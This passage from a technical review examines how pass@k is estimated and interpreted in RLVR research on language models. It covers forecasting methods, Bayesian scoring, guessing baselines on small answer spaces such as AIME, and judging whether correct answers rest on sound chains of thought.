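2. Choose a family of distributions for p, such as a beta distribution with an adjustable maximum. The maximum is needed because the best success rate on a hard benchmark may be only 0.01 or 0.1.
3. Divide the range of p into bins, and choose the parameters that make the observed number of problems in each bin most likely. Problems without a success go into the lowest bin, since the data show how many there are but not where they lie between 0 and 1/n.
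4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to predict pass@k at any k.

They compared this method with the usual one, which fits a straight line to the pass@k curve on logarithmic axes. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller. The straight-line fit would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling to reach the same accuracy.

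Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to both methods. A straight-line fit treats the points on a pass@k curve as independent and equally noisy, but they come from the same outputs and have different variances. The fit also assumes that the power law already holds at small k. If the average failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2, a line through k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.36% at k = 1,000, while the true rate is 2.6%. On real data, their straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%. They argue that the binned fit distorts the distribution of success probabilities. When they applied it to probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it placed too many problems near zero, and on real benchmarks it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

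Their own method fits a beta distribution directly to the success counts, without bins. For any a and b, the beta-binomial formula gives the probability of the observed number of successes on each problem. They choose the a and b that make all the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. The formula allows a different number of attempts on each problem, so they can also choose which problem to sample next. They pick the one with the fewest successes so far and break ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. As a result, most of the budget goes to hard problems.

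The following are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for predicting pass@1,000 from a total of 256 samples. They come from a simulation with 64 problems whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Fitting method | Equal samples per problem | More samples for hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial (Kazdan and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

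An even spread is a beta distribution, so both methods assume the right family here. The simulation therefore compares ways of fitting, but does not test how well a beta distribution describes a real benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues also used real data with 10,000 attempts per problem, on mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their forecasts for k up to 1,000 were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They acknowledge that even with unlimited sampling, their forecast would converge to the best-fitting beta distribution, which may not give the true pass@k.

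The rule for choosing problems also wastes samples on impossible ones. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues derive that the ideal number of samples for a problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k − 1), where p is the chance that a single sample solves it. This number is greatest at p = 1/(2k) and zero for impossible problems, but nobody knows in advance which problems are impossible, so the program keeps sampling them. The rule helps most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones, and little when most problems are hard, which is the usual case in disputes about a model's limits.

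*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited problems. If p is a problem's chance of being solved in one attempt, the success counts from n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across the population of problems. Pass@k depends on averages up to p^k. Two populations can therefore produce identical results at n = 64 but diverge at larger k, with the failure rate falling as 1/(k + 1) in one and eventually falling exponentially in the other. Any forecast beyond n relies on an assumed distribution of p to supply the missing averages.

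Singh and Singh used data from Brown and colleagues to calculate what an evaluation with 16 samples per problem and unlimited problems could establish about pass@1,000. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the highest failure rate compatible with the results was 183 times the lowest. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it was 2,612 times the lowest. With 64 samples per problem, the range on MATH shrank to about 3%, so a modest increase in samples per problem can sometimes be enough for a precise estimate.

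The beta-binomial forecast failed most clearly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where it understated the failure rate at k = 1,000 by a factor of at least 85. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.0013, while all the others were above 0.2, and no beta curve fits such an outlier well. The absolute error is small because that problem adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, but the error would matter a great deal to someone asking whether the model can solve that problem.

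Singh and Singh also give a range that doesn't assume a distribution. If a share q of problems has no success after n attempts, the average failure rate at a larger k lies between q^(k/n) and q, apart from sampling error. With 40% unsolved after 128 samples, pass@1,024 could be anywhere from 60% to 99.9%.

### Bayesian evaluation and the purpose of the measurement

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with Bayes@N, a Bayesian estimate of average accuracy. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one assumes about p before testing. The default prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in N trials, the updated distribution, or posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and N − c + 1 and mean (c + 1)/(N + 2). Three successes in ten trials give a posterior mean of 0.33 and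 a 95% credible interval of 0.11 to 0.61, which means that p has a 95% posterior probability of being in that range.

The Bayes@N benchmark score is the average of the posterior means, and its variance is calculated from the posterior variances. Two models count as different only if the gap between their scores is large relative to the combined uncertainty. The interval around a score covers uncertainty about performance on the benchmark's problems, but not on new problems. With the default prior, Bayes@N ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the Bayesian calculation adds the intervals, but any advantage in ranking comes from using the average.

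Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times each on four sets of competition problems and counted the trials needed before the ranking matched the final one and stopped changing. On the HMMT set, Bayes@N needed 44 trials on average and the best pass@k score needed about 70. On BrUMO, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME25, neither method's ranking settled reliably within 80 trials. Models with similar accuracy need more trials to rank. In a simulation of two models with average accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems, 80 trials gave the right order 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence required 199 trials.

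These results favour average accuracy partly because the comparison's final ranking is itself based on average accuracy over 80 trials. If model A has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and model B has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, B leads on average accuracy by 45% to 30%, but A leads on pass@8 by 94% to 50%. More trials would only make this disagreement clearer. Someone choosing a model to answer each question once should prefer B, but B's lead in average accuracy does not measure how many problems A could solve with more attempts.

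Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, accept part of this reply. They rank new models by comparing their answers with those of six reference models, and criticise pass@10 for failing to separate models of similar strength. On 20 questions, pass@10 was the only measure that rated Llama-4-Maverick equal to DeepSeek-R1. They still grant that such scores establish "meaningful performance ceilings". Two models can have similar ceilings even when one is much more reliable.

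Besides average accuracy, Bayesian methods can estimate how many problems have a success probability above a chosen threshold. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the posterior for each problem. In a single run, an agent correctly answered 17 of 27 web-search questions. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a success probability above 0.9 was six.

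To save samples, Kher and colleagues calculate after each output which problem to sample next to reduce the uncertainty about this number the most. This took 43–44% fewer outputs than sampling every problem equally on two agent benchmarks, and less than half as many on a set of dialogue comparisons. It saved almost nothing on a set of harmful requests where most success rates were close to the threshold. The same idea also helps compare two systems. In a simulation with an average of half an output per problem for each system, it identified the better one in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for equal sampling.

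Their thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, far above the success rates that matter in a crossover. With a threshold of 0.001 and a uniform prior, becoming 95% confident that a problem's success rate is below the threshold would still require about 3,000 straight failures. Adaptive sampling could reduce the number of outputs needed for easy problems, but not for problems with success rates this low.

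The choice of prior also matters a lot at large k. Under a uniform prior, a problem with no success in n attempts has an expected pass@n of about 50%, because the prior puts very little probability on tiny values of p. Brown and colleagues sampled 140 programming problems 10,000 times each, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of them. Under a uniform prior, it would be expected to solve about 43 of those 87 at k = 10,000. Singh and Singh used a different standard prior, which gives more weight to values near zero, but it still raised estimated coverage at k = 1,000 from 28.7% to 32.2%.

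## Guessing on small answer spaces

The second premise is that the accepted answers were not guesses, but checking only the final answer cannot establish this. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as "directly testing whether the correct reasoning path exists" among a model's outputs. This is fair only when lucky answers are rare, which depends on the number of possible answers and the number of attempts. The paper uses at most eight attempts. Eight blind guesses would solve 0.8% of problems with 1,000 possible answers, but 90% of multiple-choice questions with four options.

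### The chance baseline

If a problem has m possible answers and each guess is independent and equally likely to be any of them, the success probability is 1/m, so

pass@k from blind guessing = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Possible answers, m | 16 guesses | 128 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 99.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 41.9% | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 1.6% | 12.0% | 64.1% |

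Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing explains little of a high score at k = 128 but could explain much of one at k = 1,024, the budget Yue and colleagues used for AIME24. Independent guesses also waste some attempts on repeats. Guessing without repeats would solve 12.8% of AIME problems with 128 attempts and 100% with 1,000.

Models do not guess uniformly, so the right baseline may be above or below these figures. A model may guess small or round numbers, or numbers that appear in the question, more often than others. This helps if correct answers follow the same pattern, but it can hurt at large k because the model hardly ever tries some answers. For example, a model might make 90% of its guesses among 100 common answers and spread the other 10% over the remaining 900. If half of the correct answers are among the 100 common ones, the model solves 35% of problems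 at k = 128, almost three times the uniform baseline. At k = 1,024 it solves 55%, which is below the uniform baseline of 64%.

Partial reasoning can raise the baseline much further. A model that works out that an AIME answer must be a multiple of 25 has only 40 candidates left. Guessing among them gives a pass@128 of 96%, even though the model never solves the problem.

The chance score also depends on the test's format. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) calculates chance scores for Vietnamese school exams that mix multiple-choice questions, groups of four true-or-false statements and short answers. Random guessing earns 19.75% of the marks in mathematics and 27.25% in five other subjects. Submitting the same four true-or-false values for every group beats independent guessing on 18 exams, because true and false answers are not equally common. A good baseline therefore has to account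 for how common each answer is, as well as the number of possible answers.

### Comparing models with a list of common answers

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, built such a baseline for MATH. They counted how often each answer occurs in the benchmark's training set and used the k most common answers as guesses for every test problem, without looking at the problem. The ten most common answers are all whole numbers between 0 and 12. They compared three ways of producing k answers:

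1. Sampling k outputs from a model in the usual way.
2. Listing the k most common training-set answers.
3. A mixture, in which the first 1, 5 or 10 answers come from the model and the rest from the list.

The mathematics comparison reused the outputs that Brown and colleagues had collected on 128 MATH problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 attempts at each. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 answers from the list solved 91%, and the list alone solved 73%.

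To measure what a model adds to the list, Yona and colleagues define normalised coverage as

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage).

The value is 1 if the model solves everything, 0 if it only matches the list, and negative if it does worse than the list. It is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) = 0.89 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.67 for the ten-sample mixture.

Yona and colleagues take the mixture's success as a sign that models either know an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at k = 100 fit this view well, since the mixture and ordinary sampling both solved 83% of problems. At k = 1,000, however, ordinary sampling solved 94% and the mixture 87%. For the larger model, ordinary sampling solved 97% and the mixture 91%, a difference of about eight problems out of 128. Continued sampling therefore found some answers that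 ten samples and a long list of guesses did not.

The overlap between the two methods also does not show that the model guessed. Suppose a model solves a problem by sound reasoning once in 300 attempts, and the answer is 5. The list would also solve that problem, so coverage cannot distinguish skill from guessing there.

The team ran the same comparison with two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models on 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions. The models answered without a chain of thought, and each type of question, such as the position a footballer plays, had its own list of answers. At large k, the lists beat every model overall. Among the types the team examined separately, the number of distinct answers in the training set ranged from 52 to 9,608. Listing beat sampling on the types with the fewest answers and lost on those with the most.

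### The Pythia models

Yona and colleagues found that all eight Pythia models, including the largest at 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list of common answers. The eight include Pythia-160M, whose rise on MATH from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 had looked like evidence of hidden ability.

Their comparison stops at 1,000 attempts, but the conclusion for Pythia-160M also holds at 10,000. The list already solves 73% of the same problems after 1,000 guesses, and more guesses cannot lower that figure. The model solves 57% in 10,000 attempts, so its normalised coverage is −0.59 or lower.

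A model could have some real ability and still score below the list because it keeps repeating the same wrong answers, so a score below the list does not prove that the model was guessing. The list contains k different answers, while k samples from a model usually contain far fewer. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that methods that make a model's answers more varied might beat their baselines by more.

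To check more directly, the team sampled ten chains of thought from Pythia-12B that had ended in a correct answer. In nine of them, the reasoning was wrong. In one of these, two cyclists start 13 miles apart and ride towards each other, and the task is to find how far one of them has ridden when they meet. The model multiplied 2 by 5 to get 10 miles for the first cyclist, wrote the equation 10 = 4x without explanation, and concluded that x = 5. The equation gives 2.5, but 5 is the correct answer and one of the ten most common answers in the training set.

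Ten chains are a small sample, and the exact 95% interval for the share that are faulty runs from about 55% to over 99%. Even at the lower end, most of the model's accepted answers would have come with bad reasoning. Together with the poor performance against the list, this makes guessing a much better explanation of the Pythia curves than latent skill.

### A newer model on AIME

The models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and Pythia was weak at mathematics even then. The baseline can also be applied to models used in RLVR research. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, before and after GRPO training. The table below compares those scores with independent uniform guessing among 1,000 answers. The adjusted columns apply the normalised-coverage formula with uniform guessing in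 place of the list.

| k | Uniform guessing | Base model | Base model, adjusted | GRPO model | GRPO model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2% | 29.6% | 27% | 32.8% | 31% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 33.6% | 29% | 36.9% | 33% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30% | 41.7% | 34% |
| 256 | 22.6% | 43.3% | 27% | 47.8% | 33% |

The base model's score at k = 32 is more than nine times the baseline, so blind guessing cannot explain it. But between k = 32 and k = 256, the model's coverage rises by almost 14 points while its adjusted score stays between 27% and 30%. Blind guessing on the unsolved problems would produce about as many additional successes.

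The later successes could still be real solutions, but the curve alone gives little reason to count them as evidence of latent skill. A model that solves a hard problem by sound reasoning once in 1,000 attempts has the same curve as one that guesses among 1,000 answers. The trained model's adjusted score is also flat over this range, and it stays above the base model's at every k up to 256.

### How guessing could produce a crossover

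Guessing matters most to the argument about RLVR if it helps the base model more than the trained one. That could easily happen, because reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied, and a model that gives fewer different answers has fewer chances to guess the right one.

In a hypothetical set of 30 AIME problems, the base model and the trained model can both solve 15 by reasoning. The base model succeeds on these in 20% of attempts and the trained model in 90%. Neither can solve the other 15 by reasoning, so both guess. The base model guesses evenly among all 1,000 possible answers, while the trained model guesses among only 50, which include the correct answer for 5% of these problems.

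| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 128 | 56% | 52% |
| 1,024 | 82% | 53% |

The curves cross, and the base model ends almost 30 points ahead, even though both models can solve the same problems by reasoning. Real models won't guess this evenly, but the example shows why any comparison at large k must include the guessing baseline.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* that a base model's advantage at large k mainly reflects how varied its outputs are, which can be misleading when there are few possible answers. Their example is a set of probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics tasks. The test set contains only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model in their experiments, solved every problem within 8,192 attempts.

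Someone who knew the 30 answers and guessed among them at random would reach 98.7% after 128 attempts. This guesser has an advantage over the model, which does not know the list, but 8,192 attempts is 64 times as many. A perfect score after 8,192 attempts could come from a model that can do the mathematics or from one that can only produce plausible-looking numbers. The team proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model succeeds in at least a set share of attempts, a measure called Cover@τ.

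### Removing problems that are easy to guess

To limit guessing, Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual benchmarks and tried to remove guessable problems from AIME24. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B to answer each AIME24 problem repeatedly without a chain of thought, and removed those it answered correctly at least once but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. They kept problems that it often answered correctly because they thought these were probably easy enough to solve with valid reasoning.

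The filter reduced the 30 problems to 18. On the remaining problems, the pass@k curves followed a similar pattern to before, with the base model overtaking its trained counterpart at large k. This is evidence against the simplest guessing explanation, in which the base model catches up by hitting answers it could just as well have produced without reasoning.

The team calls the filter heuristic, and what it removes depends on how many direct answers they sample. With 1,000 equally likely answers, a blind guesser making about 510 attempts per problem would get at least one correct answer on 40% of problems, and the filter would discard those problems. It can also discard a problem that the model solves properly but rarely, which is the kind of evidence that supporters of latent skill are looking for.

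A more serious weakness is that the filter tests guesses made without reasoning, while the model in the main experiment guesses after writing a chain of thought. If the chain correctly narrows 1,000 answers to 40, the model can guess the answer to a problem that the filter classified as unguessable. Only 18 problems remain after filtering, so each is worth 5.6 percentage points, and a lead of fewer than six problems would not pass the exact paired test at the 5% level. The filtered curves therefore show that the crossover can survive the removal of some guessable problems, but they provide little evidence of how large it is without guessing.

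A less drastic approach would keep all 30 problems and use the direct answers as a baseline for each one. If a model is right in 0.2% of direct attempts and 2% of attempts with a chain of thought, the chain is clearly helping. If both rates are 0.2%, the model does no better with a chain than by guessing. Comparing rates this low would take thousands of samples per problem.

### Requiring more than one success

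Another remedy is to require more correct answers than luck would normally produce. If the requirement is strict, lucky success becomes rare after only a few answers. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that, with five options, a random guesser gets ten out of ten right only about once in ten million tries.

Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, used a softer version for medical records. They wanted to know in advance whether a small Llama model could learn a task from RLVR alone or first needed training on worked examples. For medical calculations, they used pass@12 in four categories of problem and a stricter version of it in the three where the answer comes from a limited set. Across the seven categories, the starting model's scores explained 91% of the variation in how much RLVR improved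 accuracy.

They then moved to a task with only three labels. Given a patient's record and a clinical trial, the model had to decide whether the patient was eligible, excluded or irrelevant to the trial. Twelve random guesses would include the right label 99.2% of the time, so ordinary pass@12 was useless. Lin and colleagues again used the stricter version, called Reliable Pass@k, which applies two conditions to each example:

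1. The correct label appears at least ⌈k/C⌉ + 2 times, where C is the number of labels and the brackets mean rounding up. With k = 12 and C = 3, this requires six correct answers.
2. The entropy of the model's labels is below 0.8 × log C, which rules out cases where its answers are spread too evenly.

The first condition alone lowers the pass rate of a uniform guesser with three labels from 99.2% to 17.8%, and the two conditions together lower it to 2.5%. Under this measure, the Llama model passed 42% of the examples labelled "excluded", 3% of those labelled "irrelevant" and none of those labelled "eligible".

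These conditions remove random guessing but not bias. A model that always answers "excluded" would have zero entropy, pass every example with that label, and fail all the others. The Llama model's results show a similar skew, so its 42% may partly reflect a preference for one label.

The measure also did not consistently predict what RLVR could achieve. After RLVR without worked examples, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 4 to 64 for "eligible", the label with no reliable passes. For "irrelevant", it fell from 29 to less than 1. Training can apparently build on occasional correct answers that do not meet a reliability threshold, whether or not they began as guesses.

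The first condition could also be applied to AIME. With 1,000 possible answers and 1,024 samples, it would require four correct samples instead of one, so a uniform guesser would pass about 2% of problems rather than 64%. However, a model with a real success rate of one in 1,000 would fail just as often as the guesser. Any rule that filters out lucky guesses with this many samples also filters out most of the rare successes that claims of latent skill depend on.

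### Mathematics compared with code

Another way to deal with guessing is to choose tasks where it almost never works. A program usually has to produce the right output for many different inputs to pass a set of unit tests. *AceReason-Nemotron* cites this as its reason for using LiveCodeBench version 6 in its largest comparison, with 1,024 outputs per problem. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 10 points higher than its starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024, so there was no crossover.

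Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to the difference between mathematics and code in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which trained a stronger starting model with the same recipe. On AIME25, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. On LiveCodeBench version 6, it was still 5 points at k = 128. They attribute the shrinking gain on AIME25 to its small answer space, which would let the weaker model catch up by guessing.

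Uniform guessing can't explain why the gap shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2. If both models had guessed uniformly on the problems they hadn't solved after eight attempts, another 120 attempts would have reduced the gap only to 7.4 points. Reducing it to 1.2 would take guesses that are right about once in 60 attempts. The models could guess that well if they narrowed down the answers first, but the starting model may also have solved some of the problems properly at a low rate. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the 8.3-point gap corresponds to two or three of them. The contrast with code is consistent with guessing but is weak evidence for it.

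Yue and colleagues argue that blind guessing cannot cause the crossover, because the crossover also appears in code, where blind guessing cannot produce working programs. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with a version trained with RLVR on 12,000 programming problems, using LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They also compared DeepCoder-14B with its starting model, using only LiveCodeBench. They report that the starting models caught up with the trained ones and overtook them at large k, as in mathematics.

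The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, which supports the claim that code is hard to guess. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little code. This also fits the guessing explanation, because a weak model can guess a common number by chance but not a working program.

The defence therefore rebuts the claim that crossovers are only an effect of lucky numerical guesses, if the unit tests are strong enough to reject wrong programs. It is less useful for judging a particular result in mathematics, because a crossover in code does not show how much of a base model's lead on AIME at k = 1,024 comes from guessing. The toy example above shows that the amount could be large. A model might also make informed guesses about method in code, trying several standard algorithms without understanding which one fits the problem, and the tests would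 accept the one that works.

The results on code also conflict. DeepCoder-14B and the 14-billion-parameter AceReason model were both trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Yue and colleagues found a crossover for the first, while *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that the second kept its lead over that model up to k = 64, the largest budget in the comparison. Guessing is an unlikely reason for the difference, since both tests used code. Differences in the training recipes, the benchmark versions or the range of k are more plausible explanations. All of these starting models had already gone through instruction tuning or learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the code results give only indirect support to claims about what pretraining alone puts into a model.

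## Right answers from flawed reasoning

The third premise is that the reasoning behind the accepted answers is sound. A model may choose a sensible method, make mistakes and still reach the right number, so testing this premise requires reading the chains of thought.

### How a flawed solution can pass

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected right answers that the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached through faulty reasoning. One comes from an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus ABCD whose vertices lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus.

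A sound solution uses the fact that the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular. If BD has slope m, then AC has slope −1/m, and substituting y = mx into the equation gives

BD² = 480(1 + m²)/(6 − 5m²).

Both diagonals must meet the hyperbola, so m² has to lie between 5/6 and 6/5. As m² falls towards 5/6, BD² falls towards 480 without reaching it, so the answer is 480.

The model also answered 480, but it got there like this:

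1. It stated that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other. That is false, and for a square BD² would be 960.
2. It wrote a for the length of a diagonal and placed a point of the hyperbola at (a/2, a/2). The corners of the square are a/2 from the origin, but this point is √2 times as far away.
3. It put the point into the equation and found a² = 480, half the correct value for a square.

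The first mistake doubled the answer and the second halved it, so they cancelled out. The same happens for any hyperbola x²/u − y²/v = 1 with v greater than u, where the sound solution and the flawed one both give 4uv/(v − u). Changing the numbers in the problem would therefore not expose either mistake.

The same model probably guessed the answer to a problem about a tetrahedron. It wrote down volume formulas with several wrong entries, never evaluated them, and then gave the correct answer, 104. It may instead have remembered the answer from its training data. On a third problem, which asks for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6), it tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4 and declared this the maximum. The answer is right, but the model did not show that no other values give a larger result.

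The tetrahedron answer shows almost no skill. The incomplete argument shows that the model can spot a promising candidate, which is often enough to answer a competition question but not to prove the result. A strict grader would reject both, so the share of solutions counted as sound depends partly on the grading standard.

### Checks by hand

Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that each model solved, meaning those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read the chains of thought behind the right answers. They counted the problems with at least one correct chain. The AIME24 problems are those left after they filtered out problems with guessable answers. The table gives exact 95% intervals, which treat the problems as a random sample.

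| Problem set | Model | Problems with a correct chain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 24 of 25 | 80% to 99.9% |
| GSM8K | RLVR | 23 of 25 | 74% to 99% |
| AIME24, filtered | Base | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
| AIME24, filtered | RLVR | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
| Visual problems | Original | 7 of 8 | 47% to 99.7% |
| Visual problems | RLVR | 7 of 8 | 47% to 99.7% |

The base model also solved a seventh AIME24 problem, but the team left it out because the chain of thought skipped steps and they could not tell whether the reasoning was correct.

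These results are good evidence that a base model's rare successes are not all accidents. They are too few to show whether the base model or the trained model reasons better, and the AIME24 intervals are so wide that the true share could be well under half.

The results also do not show how many of the accepted chains were sound. A problem solved in just under 5% of 1,024 attempts has about 50 right answers, and it counts if at least one of them has a correct chain.

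The team's standard for a correct chain may also have been fairly lenient. They printed two chains they counted as correct, picked from Qwen2.5-7B's 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME24 questions. One, about placing digits in a grid, is sound. In the other, the model had to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It set up the right equation but added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculated 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled when it subtracted, so it reached the correct answer, 73. With only the first error, it would have got 39⅔. The chain clearly uses the right method, but a grader who checks every step would reject it.

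Brown and colleagues had earlier graded reasoning chains individually instead of checking whether each problem had at least one correct chain. They read 105 chains that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written for GSM8K problems, three per problem, all ending in the expected answer. For problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of 15 chains were correct, one was flawed, and the other three came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. Correct chains made up 27 of 30 for problems solved in 10–25% of attempts, 28 of 30 for those solved in 25–75%, and 30 of 30 for those solved more often.

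In this sample, the reasoning behind rare successes was therefore nearly as sound as the reasoning behind common ones, although the hardest group contained only five problems. GSM8K is also a favourable test because its problems need only a few steps of arithmetic. On the harder MATH benchmark, Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B chains that reached the correct answer and found flawed reasoning in nine. A result from one model and benchmark is weak evidence about another.

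### Counting only sound chains

People cannot read the hundreds of thousands of chains behind a pass@k curve. Wen and colleagues therefore asked another language model to judge them, and proposed a measure called CoT-Pass@K. An output counts as a success only if its final answer is right and the judge approves its chain of thought. If d of a problem's n outputs meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K).

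This is Chen and colleagues' estimator with d in place of c, the number of right answers. Wen and colleagues also report d/c, the share of right answers with correct chains, averaged over problems.

Suppose a base model produces 1,024 outputs for one problem, and 20 of them have the right answer. If only one of those 20 has a sound chain of thought, then just 5% of the right answers come with sound reasoning.

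| | K = 1 | K = 128 | K = 512 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@K | 2.0% | 93% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| CoT-Pass@K | 0.1% | 12.5% | 50% | 100% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the model at K = 128, but they agree at K = 1,024 because each then depends only on whether the pool contains at least one success.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a much larger model. Its instructions were to look for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, then state whether the solution was free of errors. The incomplete argument about the maximum fails by this standard, and the chain about the town's residents should too.

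The judge assessed each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which pass a chain if any, a majority or all of the verdicts are positive. If the judge made a mistake 20% of the time, independently on each run, a flawed chain would pass 49% of the time under the "any" rule, 10% under the majority rule and 0.8% under the "all" rule. The "all" rule would also reject about half of the sound chains. Real verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misses an error once may well miss it again.

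### What the measure found

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, DAPO-Qwen-32B was one of the two trained models whose large lead on AIME24 disappeared at large k. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern with ordinary pass@K, where the base model caught up with the trained one and in places overtook it.

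Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered the answers. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, since the base model could already solve most of those problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems all had whole-number answers.

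The AIME results show that one model can overtake another in right answers without overtaking it in solutions the judge approves. However, the results come from one pair of models and 30 problems a year, and they depend on a judge that may miss errors or reject sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, mainly on problems where the base model had a few right answers but none with approved reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections.

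In the published version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a test that does not score the chains by the judge's verdicts. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B on chains from different stages of reinforcement learning and tested the copies on AIME. Copies trained on chains from later stages did better, and one trained on DAPO-Qwen-32B's chains nearly matched that model's pass@1. Later chains were generally better for training even when the judge had marked them as flawed.

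This suggests that reinforcement learning improves the reasoning chains in ways that grading them as sound or flawed only partly captures. The trained model might, for example, work in smaller steps or check its results. The test compares the chains each model typically writes, so it cannot show whether the base model would occasionally write equally good ones. Wen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such chains "cannot be directly sampled from base LLMs".

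The first version called pass@K itself a flawed measure of reasoning, while the published version accepts it for code and objects mainly to its use on math problems with easily guessed answers. The published version also adds comparisons on six versions of LiveCodeBench, where AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most versions. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, stayed ahead of the same starting model on version 6. As in the earlier code comparisons, the starting model already had training beyond pretraining.

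### Why rewarding answers could improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why RLVR should improve reasoning chains even though it rewards only the final answer. Here s is the probability that a sampled chain is sound, α is the probability of a right answer after a sound chain, and β is the same probability after a flawed one. The main assumption is that α is greater than β, which the 2025 version calls "logical coherence" and the 2026 version calls "Logic Prior". The theorem also assumes that the groups of outputs are large and contain both right and wrong answers.

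GRPO converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, σ. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β, so the expected advantages are

sound chains: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

flawed chains: −s(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β and s is strictly between 0 and 1, the first is positive and the second is negative. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely, so sound chains should become more common on average.

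If s = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.18 and σ is 0.38, so sound chains get an average advantage of +1.87 and flawed chains get −0.21. But half of the right answers come from flawed chains, and GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +2.13, the same as a right answer from a sound chain.

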